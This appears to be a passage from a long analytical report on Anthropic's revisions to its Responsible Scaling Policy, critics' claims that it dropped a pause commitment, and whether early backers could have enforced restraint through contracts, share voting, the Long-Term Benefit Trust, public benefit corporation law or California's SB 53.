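
Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and made AI companies' future commitments harder to trust. He gives the company credit for saying so before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He also sees a pattern. People first heard that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and later that it had never promised this. Then they heard that the RSP was a firm commitment, and later that the company could always revise it. He now wants Anthropic's employees to describe their plans as things they "intend" to do.

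Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka thinks it was unworkable, and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. He still wants people to hold the company accountable.

On LessWrong, the commenter aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the promise to pause. Aysja called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it.

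Critics most often quote Hubinger's reply to someone who complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person evidently hadn't read the policy. He now says he was describing the text at the time, not promising that it would never change, and Thomas agrees that critics have taken the comment out of context. One commenter replied that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition. Hubinger had also given a substantial chance that the policy would make Anthropic pause at some point, and Habryka then set up a prediction market on whether it ever would. By April 2026 the market was at about 0%.

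Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. He thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that they had also helped the company raise money from safety-conscious investors. Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment but thought that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric was a significantly bigger deal". His answer implies that talk of not pushing the frontier helped the company hire, whether or not anyone had promised it. He would not discuss fundraising, except to say that the Series A came long before the RSP.

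The Series B also came before the RSP, so the policy could only have reassured the early investors after they had invested, or persuaded them to keep supporting the company. The people who could have relied on it from the start were employees who joined after September 2023, later investors, and those deciding what the AI safety movement should campaign for.

Habryka thinks the effect on campaigning did the most harm. In 2023 the movement could have asked governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power that companies use for training. Instead, by his rough estimate, about 60% of its talent and money went into plans built on testing models for danger and acting on the results. Others replied that he overstated the share, since a lot of work went into making models safer. Karnofsky thinks there was even less political support for slowing AI down immediately.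 If he is right, the movement lost less by choosing conditional commitments than Habryka believes.

Williams and Freund take a position between the two sides. They were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that Anthropic gave many people the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct them. They also think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" most of the time. They would have liked more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

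### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that the appendix on competitors doesn't cover, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. Anthropic also promises complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas in version 3.0 it promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance.

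The most important threshold in the current version concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if companies use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Progress at twice that rate would mean making two years' gains in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

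On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself appear to meet the threshold.

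METR, an outside reviewer, had already examined part of the evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of double. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

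This is more scrutiny than the old policy produced, and METR could publish its disagreement. But Anthropic could decide which evidence readers saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

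Anthropic has met the threshold, so it plans to do ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development work, use AI to check the logs, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. The policy's plans for this stage don't include a pause, so the training delay Anthropic announced later in November went beyond them.

The old policy would have required much more. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the same measure, two years of progress in one, for its highest threshold on AI research. This was one of the thresholds that Karnofsky thought the company couldn't prepare for without something close to a pause. The comparison isn't exact, because the old threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November decision was based partly on forecasts. But if Anthropic hadn't replaced version 2.2 less than nine months before that decision, it would probably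 soon have had to stop, use the escape clause or rewrite the policy.

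## Could early backers have enforced restraint?

Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy because nobody outside the company had the legal power to stop it. In theory, the early backers had other legal instruments, but nothing made public so far would have let them stop Anthropic from releasing the world's best model.

| Instrument | Who could use it | Against what | Likely remedy |
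|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | The person who received it | Breaking a clear promise that the person relied on | Damages, if the person lost money |
| Shareholder votes | Holders of voting shares | Whatever came to a vote, mainly the choice of some directors | Different directors |
| Investment contract | The investors who signed it | Breach of its terms, which are mostly secret | Damages or a court order |
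| Certificate of incorporation | Shareholders | Acts it forbids, with no known limit on releases | A court order |
| Public benefit corporation law | Holders of enough shares | Failing to balance profit with the public purpose | A court order, rarely damages |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | Poor choices by the directors it elects | Different directors |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Breaking the company's own published safety framework | Fines |

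### Private assurances and investment contracts

Even if Moskovitz is right that Amodei gave him a commitment, he would have had trouble enforcing it. A court would look for a clear promise, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a launch "meaningfully" advances the frontier. Investment contracts also commonly include a term that cancels earlier spoken promises. The biggest problem is that courts mostly compensate people for lost money, and anyone who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 has profited greatly from the conduct he would be suing over. The harm Moskovitz feared would fall on everyone else, and they had no promise to enforce. Gwern would have had an even weaker case, because he described a policy rather than a promise.

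A written term in the Series A contract would have been much stronger. The contract isn't public, but a footnote to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* discloses that the 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", an early version of the Trust, which was not due to elect its first director until 2023. So the founders and their first investors did agree in writing on a way to keep the company to its mission, but as far as anyone has said, it covered who would choose directors and not what those directors could release. The contract might also limit releases, but an investor who had such a term would probably have mentioned it during the argument over Claude 3.

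### What could shareholders vote on?

The Series A shares apparently carried votes, unlike most of the shares FTX bought in the Series B. But shareholders elect directors and approve major changes to the company; they don't vote on whether to release a model. The early backers had little say even over directors. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors, to be filled by a vote of those who had invested in the Series C or later, which excluded anyone who had invested only in the first two rounds.

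Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, Series A investors had the unusual power to block one of the two ways stockholders could override the Trust. The first way required 85% of all the voting stock. The second, which Series A investors could block by refusing their consent, required the approval of three separate groups: 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. This power might have helped them protect the Trust, but it gave them no way to make anyone hold back a model.

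Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 described a new voting structure with a single Class F share, owned by a company whose members are the seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Information had reported in August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the founders had never had extra voting power.

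Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9% of the votes, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the two main exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. It has no claim on profits, so the founders can give away nearly all their wealth and keep control.

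None of the five classes of stock in the new structure is reserved for early investors, so the Series A investors have presumably lost their separate say over the Trust. Moskovitz and Tallinn now have no more votes than someone who bought the same number of shares on the Nasdaq.

### Suing over the public purpose

Anthropic's certificate commits it to a public purpose, which early backers might have asked a court to enforce. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 certificate described this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced the quoted phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither wording mentions other companies, the frontier or when to release a model.

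OpenAI's 2018 charter was more specific about competitors. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of "close". OpenAI did not promise never to lead, and it could decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious, but the charter did describe a situation in which it would give way. A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to give way would have had to argue that the word "responsibly" implied it.

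Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated public purpose. The public can't sue if they get this wrong. Only shareholders can, and they need to own enough of the company:

- At a private company, the people suing must own at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them.
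- At a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

Some early backers could probably have met the first test, owning 2% of the shares. Wei Dai remembers Anthropic being valued at $1 billion in its Series A. At that price, 2% cost about $20 million, and the whole $124 million round bought roughly 12%. FTX later held about 8%, and the rule counts both voting and non-voting shares.

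The test became far easier to meet when Anthropic listed, because the minimum stake fell from 2% of the company to $2 million in shares. Zinner gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the second day of trading, so $2 million would have bought about 22,500 shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which would make 2% about 339 million shares, worth some $30 billion, or about 15,000 times the new minimum. A moderately rich critic could now bring a case alone, or a group of employees could bring one together, although they would also have to follow the usual rules for shareholders who sue on a company's behalf.

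Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. Delaware's law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Merely owning shares doesn't count as a conflict. Even directors who fail to strike the right balance usually don't have to pay damages, so a shareholder could realistically hope only for a court order to change course.

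Anthropic's directors could easily give a reason for competing at the frontier. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the Trust, reported in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed safety and commercial success go together. They wrote that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it was also "a leader in technical development and commercialization". A judge could find this unconvincing and still decide that a sensible director might believe it.

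The same protection would have covered directors who chose restraint. If they had held back a profitable model because they thought releasing it would encourage racing, a shareholder who wanted more profit would have struggled to win a case against them. So the law allowed Anthropic to do what Moskovitz and Gwern say they expected, but didn't require it.

### How much power does the Trust have?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove directors. Its trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Under the original 2023 plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. It now fills four of the board's seven seats.

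The Trust gained a working majority later than that suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors chosen by the Trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A fourth, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, only a month after Narasimhan joined, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Because the chief executive breaks ties, Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote even if all the Trust's directors opposed him, unless he had a conflict of interest.

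An earlier rule had a similar effect. For certain matters listed in a secret agreement, the board needed the support of either the investors' director or 61% of all directors. Three out of five directors is only 60%, so if those matters included dismissing the chief executive, three directors chosen by the Trust couldn't have done it by themselves. loops found that the September 2026 certificate no longer contained this rule.

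#### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Most of the original five had clear ties to effective altruism. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, part of the group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has supported. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and founded the Alignment Research Center. The fifth, Jason Matheny, ran the RAND Corporation and was better known for his work on national security.

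Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April. By late 2026 Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving, as chair. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was vacant. Christiano had joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

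The first trustees might not have slowed Anthropic down, despite their ties to the movement, and their successors still might. But early backers who supported the Trust because people like themselves would run it can no longer count on such people being in charge. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

#### What it can stop

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's stock-market filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they think Anthropic is racing, they can advise it to slow down, or replace directors and hope the new ones slow it down. Anthropic must notify the Trust of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but there is no sign that it needs the Trust's permission for an ordinary release.

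In 2023, Anthropic described the Trust's job in words close to what the early backers wanted. It wrote that the Trust could encourage leaders to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of "prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". The quoted phrase describes racing fairly well, but a company can release its models first without putting that above everything else. Anthropic also wrote that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in its ordinary commercial strategy.

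An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives one of the company's committees a more direct power: it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Kevin Frazier, a law professor Stokel-Walker interviewed, could find no explicit rule in Anthropic's filing about who has the final say on such a release. Formal power can still fail. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

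#### Who can change the Trust?

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power, reasoning that Anthropic would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

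AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that trustees might avoid upsetting investors who could override them, even if the investors never did so. Its particular concern was that Amazon and Google might control many of the votes, but their shares have none. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that amending the certificate's rules on the Trust also required approval from 75% of the board. Once the Trust had elected three of the five directors, those three could have blocked such a change. The post's author still wanted to see the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, because it might allow changes by another route.

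loops found no way for shareholders to override the Trust in the September 2026 certificate, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The balance of power then shifted again with the listing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the stock-market filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. (Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.) If he is right, the people best placed to remove this check on Anthropic's leaders are the leaders themselves and their staff. The staff could still refuse, and some of them joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety.

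There is a respectable argument for making the Trust removable. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study what happened when the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's gave guardians of its social mission power over its business. They conclude that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch". An early backer who wanted a body that could restrain Anthropic would also have had to worry about how that body might use its power.

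### The concealed non-disparagement agreements

Anyone using any of these instruments would have needed evidence, and for a time Anthropic made that harder to get. It gave some departing employees severance agreements that barred them from criticising the company or telling anyone that this restriction existed.

OpenAI abandoned similar terms in May 2024 after they became public. Anthropic's became known that July, when Oliver Habryka said he was aware of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognised that its routine use of such agreements conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them. He said people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added, "We regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point".

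Habryka called this last part a straightforward lie, because the agreements he had seen clearly forbade people to mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly done so, and said that Anthropic had since released him from it. At least one employee reportedly objected to the terms at the time, without success. McCandlish's description was wrong about Nanda's agreement, though he may not have known what every agreement said.

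Anthropic fixed the problem quickly once it was public, but the agreements were in force in March 2024, when people were trying to work out what Amodei had told Moskovitz. A former employee who remembered him promising restraint might have kept quiet because of an agreement, and nobody outside would have known why. There is no evidence that this happened. Investors were apparently not covered, and most employees who leave don't get severance. But the agreements still make the silence of former staff during that argument weaker evidence for Anthropic's version.

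### What SB 53 makes enforceable

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too late for the early backers to have relied on it. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report certain dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but investors can't use the law to enforce a developer's framework.

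SB 53 therefore lets an outsider penalise a company for breaking its own written rules, which the Responsible Scaling Policy couldn't do. But the company writes the rules and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law doesn't forbid a developer from having the best model or releasing it before anyone else.

Anthropic also doesn't have to include everything it has promised elsewhere in its "frontier compliance framework." Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate whose criticisms Amodei answered in October 2026, complained that Anthropic was the first company to write such a framework as a separate and weaker document alongside its RSP, and said it had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53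 than the one that passed.

A company that wanted to bind itself could write a limit on its releases into its SB 53 framework. The attorney general could then try to enforce that limit, at least until the company changed the framework.

### A clause that might have worked

If the early backers had wanted an enforceable commitment, they could have asked for one in 2021, when Anthropic needed their money and had nothing to sell. A clause might have read like this:

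> Anthropic will not offer outsiders any model that scores more than three points above the best model a competitor has made generally available. An independent assessor will choose the tests and compare the models before each release. If a model is too far ahead, Anthropic will wait until a competitor's release closes the gap. A nonprofit with no shares in any AI company may ask a court to enforce this clause, and nobody may change it without the nonprofit's consent.

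The three-point allowance roughly follows Moskovitz's version of the understanding. A clause based on Gwern's version would have no allowance.

Such a clause would best go in the certificate of incorporation, because new investors and directors would have to accept it. Anthropic could have given the nonprofit a special share that carried a veto over amendments but no claim on profits. The Class T and Class F shares show that a Delaware company can separate power from ownership in this way.

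The veto is safer with the nonprofit, which owns no shares and so wouldn't have to turn down a fortune to keep it. If Moskovitz and Tallinn had held the veto themselves, new investors would probably have asked them to give it up by 2024. Each would have become much richer by agreeing, though they might have refused.

#### Disputed measurement

Measurement error would have made the assessor's job difficult. If the measured gap between two models had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, a model that was really two points ahead would fail the three-point test about 31% of the time, and Anthropic would have to hold it back unfairly. A model that was really five points ahead would pass about 16% of the time. A wider allowance would reduce wrongful failures but increase wrongful passes.

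The effect of such a clause would have depended on how it compared models. Claude 3 Opus roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo overall but was probably better at hard science questions, so a clause based on overall ability relative to the newest rival would probably have allowed its release, while one based on each skill separately might have blocked it. Anthropic could also have gamed the test by submitting a deliberately weakened model and improving it after release, so the assessor would have had to check later versions too.

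The allowance would also have let the frontier creep forward. If three companies took turns releasing models, each three points better than the last, ten releases would raise the frontier by 30 points without any company breaking such a clause.

#### Lost funding

Investors pay less for a company that can't take a clear lead. Suppose they would have valued Anthropic at $10 billion without the clause and $6 billion with it. To raise the Series B's $580 million, the company would have had to sell 9.7% of itself instead of 5.8%. Anthropic could have borne that, but the gap would probably have widened as rounds grew into the billions, and some investors might have refused to invest. Anthropic would then have had less money for the safety research that justified founding it.

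The clause might also have blocked the release of a model that was both safer and more capable than its rivals, leaving customers with worse products. An exception for safer models would have solved this, but Anthropic could then have argued that nearly every release qualified.

#### Competition law

A company can usually decide on its own to release products slowly. The legal risk grows if competitors agree to do so together, because an agreement to hold back better products looks like the kind of deal competition law exists to prevent. A clause in Anthropic's certificate alone would have been safer than a pact with OpenAI and Google. But lawyers would still have worried about investors with stakes in several AI companies, since a limit on Anthropic's releases could protect the value of their other shares. Tallinn, for example, had also invested in DeepMind. This is another reason to give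 the power to enforce the limit to a nonprofit that holds no shares in AI companies.

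## Did trust in Anthropic's leaders take the place of enforceable commitments?

No early backer has publicly reported asking Anthropic for an enforceable limit on its releases. Critics say the backers relied on the founders' good character and on the confidence of other people they respected, and so did not ask for enforceable terms.

The charge that trust took the place of enforceable commitments combines three claims. The first is that backers trusted the founders, which their own testimony can show. The second is that without this trust they would have obtained enforceable terms, which requires evidence that they would have asked for them and that Anthropic would have agreed. The third is that the trust was misplaced, which depends on what backers trusted the founders to do and what they could have known at the time, not just on how things turned out.

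### How much did backers rely on trust?

Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern both based their beliefs about Anthropic's future releases on what Dario Amodei told them, and neither has described asking for anything in writing. Jaan Tallinn seems to have relied on trust much less. He argued that someone else would have funded Anthropic anyway and that his profits would pay for safety work, and neither argument requires the founders to be more reliable than average.

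The most detailed account of trust overcoming doubt comes from Ivan Vendrov, an employee who joined in late 2022. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would deploy its models for people's benefit, but by November he had found that the company had already made most of those decisions. It would automate customer support to earn revenue, so that it could raise more money and train bigger models. He also couldn't see how its alignment research would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he couldn't win any of the arguments, so, he writes, "I swallow my doubts."

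This was only partly deference, because Vendrov heard his colleagues' reasons. He stresses that his role was junior and brief. Still, the plan he describes was an early sign of commercial pressure, and he saw it within weeks of Gwern's reassuring conversation with Amodei. Both accounts could be accurate, since selling customer support doesn't require the best model.

### Why shared confidence can mislead

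In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao describes effective altruism in Silicon Valley as insular, with members who largely worked with, lived with and dated one another. She is a severe critic, and this is her impression, but several of Anthropic's founders and supporters did have close family and work ties. In a group like that, many people may praise a founder because they have all heard the same story.

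Suppose a backer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the founders are reliable, meaning they would hold models back even when it became expensive. Suppose also that someone who has looked into the question is three times as likely to judge the founders favourably if they are reliable as if they aren't. One such judgement triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

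If each independent judgement multiplies the odds by three, ten of them multiply the odds by about 59,000. But if one person talks to a founder and nine others repeat what that person says, the backer hears ten endorsements and should still only multiply the odds by three.

| What lies behind the ten endorsements | Odds multiplied by | Chance the founders are reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 59,049 | 99.98% |
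| Three independent judgements, repeated by seven other people | 27 | 75% |
| One conversation, repeated by nine other people | 3 | 25% |
| Ten independent judgements, plus eight unfavourable ones that nobody mentions | 9 | 50% |

The last row assumes that an unfavourable judgement is three times as likely if the founders are unreliable as if they are reliable, so each unfavourable judgement cancels a favourable one. People did not always voice such judgements. Wei Dai, who refused to invest, thought it would be bad manners to discuss his doubts about Amodei's ideas in public at the time.

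The backers' situation was probably somewhere between the extremes. Moskovitz and Gwern each spoke to Amodei, so they weren't just repeating each other, but both relied on what he said about his own plans. If he would have reassured them equally whether or not Anthropic was going to hold back, his reassurance was no evidence either way, however many people heard it. The forum writer who regretted letting employees change the subject similarly thought that how people should interpret Amodei's statements mattered more than how good a person he was.

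Some people in the group had much better evidence than a conversation. Holden Karnofsky had lived with Amodei and known him for years, and could have seen how Amodei behaved when keeping his word was inconvenient. If Karnofsky's judgement deserved a multiplier of 30, it was worth slightly more than three of the judgements in the example, and deferring to him could have been sensible. But he was also married to Amodei's sister, and his opinion should count only once, no matter how many people repeat it.

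### What could backers have known in 2021?

The founders already had a public record. In January 2020 four of the seven, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, co-published OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Brown was also first author of the paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Other laboratories could learn from these papers that larger models were likely to perform better.

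One critic argues in a post that this record should have warned people. The critic calls the founders "moderate accelerationists" who kept speeding up AI while giving unconvincing safety reasons, and asks why they would publish results that would encourage competitors to go faster if they wanted gradual progress. The critic admits that the post isn't a balanced analysis.

Hao's *Empire of AI* supports some of the criticism. She reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language model as fast as possible, though not to release it immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large project. Some colleagues preferred to go gradually. The book came out in 2025, so most early backers couldn't have known these details, although the founders' friends may have heard about them.

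But the same record fits what Gwern says he understood. Hao summarises Amodei's view as accelerating AI development "while throttling AI adoption", which is close to training the best models without releasing them. Jack Clark, another future Anthropic founder, was OpenAI's policy director when it delayed releasing GPT-2's code for about nine months. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, apparently sooner than Amodei had intended, and he reportedly felt Sam Altman had misled him. A backer could reasonably have thought Amodei would hold models back once the decision was his.

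That backer would have been right about what Amodei wanted but could still have underestimated the pressure he would face. The scaling laws implied that each generation of models would cost much more to train. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the requirements were going to keep "going up and up and up", and that anyone who wanted to start a competitor had to do it soon. A company with those costs needs either customers or investors who expect it to find some. Although few people in 2021 could have predicted ChatGPT, anyone who had read the founders' paper could have foreseen that restraint would get harder every year. This is the best reason to think backers should have wanted more than Amodei's word.

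Some of Anthropic's supporters had already funded AI labs that came to depend on big technology firms. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, which lost a great deal of money and sold itself to Google. Karnofsky made a grant to OpenAI, which came to depend on Microsoft. The critic of the founders' record describes a cycle in which people worried about AI trust a founder, lose faith as the company becomes dependent on big technology firms, and then trust the next founder who promises to do better. Two cases are too few to show that this always happens, but they should have lowered anyone's confidence that Anthropic would be different.

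The OpenAI case can also support relying on people. OpenAI had a nonprofit board and a written charter, yet Amodei's group left because they thought its leaders couldn't be trusted. After that, a backer might well have concluded that a company's documents matter less than who runs it.

### Could they have got better terms?

The early backers may have had a strong bargaining position. Anj Midha recalls 21 of 22 venture capital firms turning Anthropic down. If funding was that scarce, the founders would have found it hard to refuse a reasonable request from Tallinn or Moskovitz. If Tallinn is right that other investors would have stepped in, refusing would have been easier.

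Trust is only one possible reason backers didn't get a limit on releases, even if they could have won one. Investors in a start-up rarely control what it sells. Some may have thought that a limit would deter later investors, or that a new company with no product was unlikely to overtake OpenAI and Google. Others may have asked and been refused. The letters and draft contracts from 2021 could show which of these happened, but nobody has published them.

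The 2021 investment documents provided for an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the backers did not rely entirely on their trust in Anthropic's leaders. But as far as anyone knows, they had only the founders' word about model releases.

Defenders can argue that trusting Anthropic's leaders was sensible because nobody drafting a contract could have foreseen what happened. A 2021 limit on launches would not have stopped a company from using a private model to build its successors, which by 2026 was one of the main worries. A badly written rule may also force people to do something foolish when their own good judgement would have let them respond to a surprise.

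This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a contract can also establish who decides when something unexpected happens, without anyone having to predict the event. Backers could have asked for an independent body with a veto over launches. If that was too much, they could have asked Anthropic to tell its investors in writing whenever it changed its release policy. This clause would have placed little burden on the company and left it free to change course. Moskovitz would then have known whether the policy had changed, and much of the 2024 argument would have been unnecessary.

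Backers may instead have counted on informal influence. Amodei has acknowledged that investors can have it, writing in a message about taking money from Gulf states that the prospect of investing in later rounds could give them "some soft power" over the company. He thought Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to their other requests, and then hold firm. The early backers had influence in 2021 because Anthropic needed their money and wanted to hire from their community. But that influence shrank as the company grew, whereas a right in the certificate of incorporation would have lasted until somebody changed it.

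Not everybody deferred to Anthropic's leaders. Tallinn discussed his investment with two of the field's leading pessimists before going ahead, and Dai formed his own view and didn't invest. As far as is known, neither asked for an enforceable limit, but Dai didn't need one, and Tallinn's reasons for investing didn't depend on Anthropic holding back.

### Was the trust misplaced?

People were probably right to trust that Amodei meant what he said in 2022, because Anthropic was keeping Claude private at the time, but those who trusted the company to hold back after the market changed were wrong. Trusting someone's sincerity is easy to confuse with trusting them to follow through, because sincere people are usually more reliable. But sincerity does little to keep someone to a plan once changed circumstances make it look mistaken.

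Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, makes a similar distinction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier was genuine, because the company made sacrifices to avoid doing so, but that other considerations eventually outweighed that reluctance. In his view, benefiting from a genuine reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. He also finds it plausible that the impression of restraint helped the company's reputation with investors and with people worried about safety. If Anthropic did make a commitment and break it, he would count that against its future promises.

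Carlsmith joined Anthropic with a good deal of distrust. He thinks the world is probably better off with the company than without it, because a leading AI company can do useful things that others can't, such as studying frightening behaviour in its own models and supporting good regulation. But he is wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing such things even when they would cripple its business. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should unilaterally drop out of the AI race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

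Carlsmith worried that taking a job at Anthropic would promote "wrongful amounts of trust" in the company, and he published his doubts partly to prevent that. Publishing them helps because readers can weigh his reasons instead of just adding his name to a list of supporters. One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were.

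Karnofsky's defence depends even less on the founders' character. In an interview given after he joined Anthropic, he said that many AI developers don't want to slow down and may not believe in the risks. He said they would welcome Anthropic dropping out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He thinks a company at the frontier can reduce the danger by developing safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for its competitors to adopt. This is a reason to want a careful company in the race, but it doesn't show that a backer in 2021 was right to support Anthropic without a limit on its releases.

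Mikhail Samin, one of the company's harshest critics, thinks employees are still making the backers' mistake. He asks them whether Anthropic's leaders would keep a promise to their own staff if doing so meant falling behind, and tells them to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave. He also reports that people familiar with the leaders' thinking told him the letter of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not affect their decisions. These sources are anonymous, and Karnofsky says the policy got many teams to work on safeguards they might otherwise have neglected. But if Samin's sources are right, even the employees who relied on the written policy were in effect relying on the leaders.

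Amodei tells critics that people should judge the company by what it has given up for safety, such as revenue from Mythos while it delayed the release. These sacrifices are much better evidence than reassuring conversations, because a company that cared only about winning would be less likely to make them. Outsiders can also check some of them for themselves. Early backers had little of this evidence, and Kelsey Piper's reporting from inside the company came only in October 2026. Amodei doesn't ask for unquestioning trust. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, he writes that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size almost every day. Mowshowitz thinks the company can be the best of the available developers and still not be good enough.

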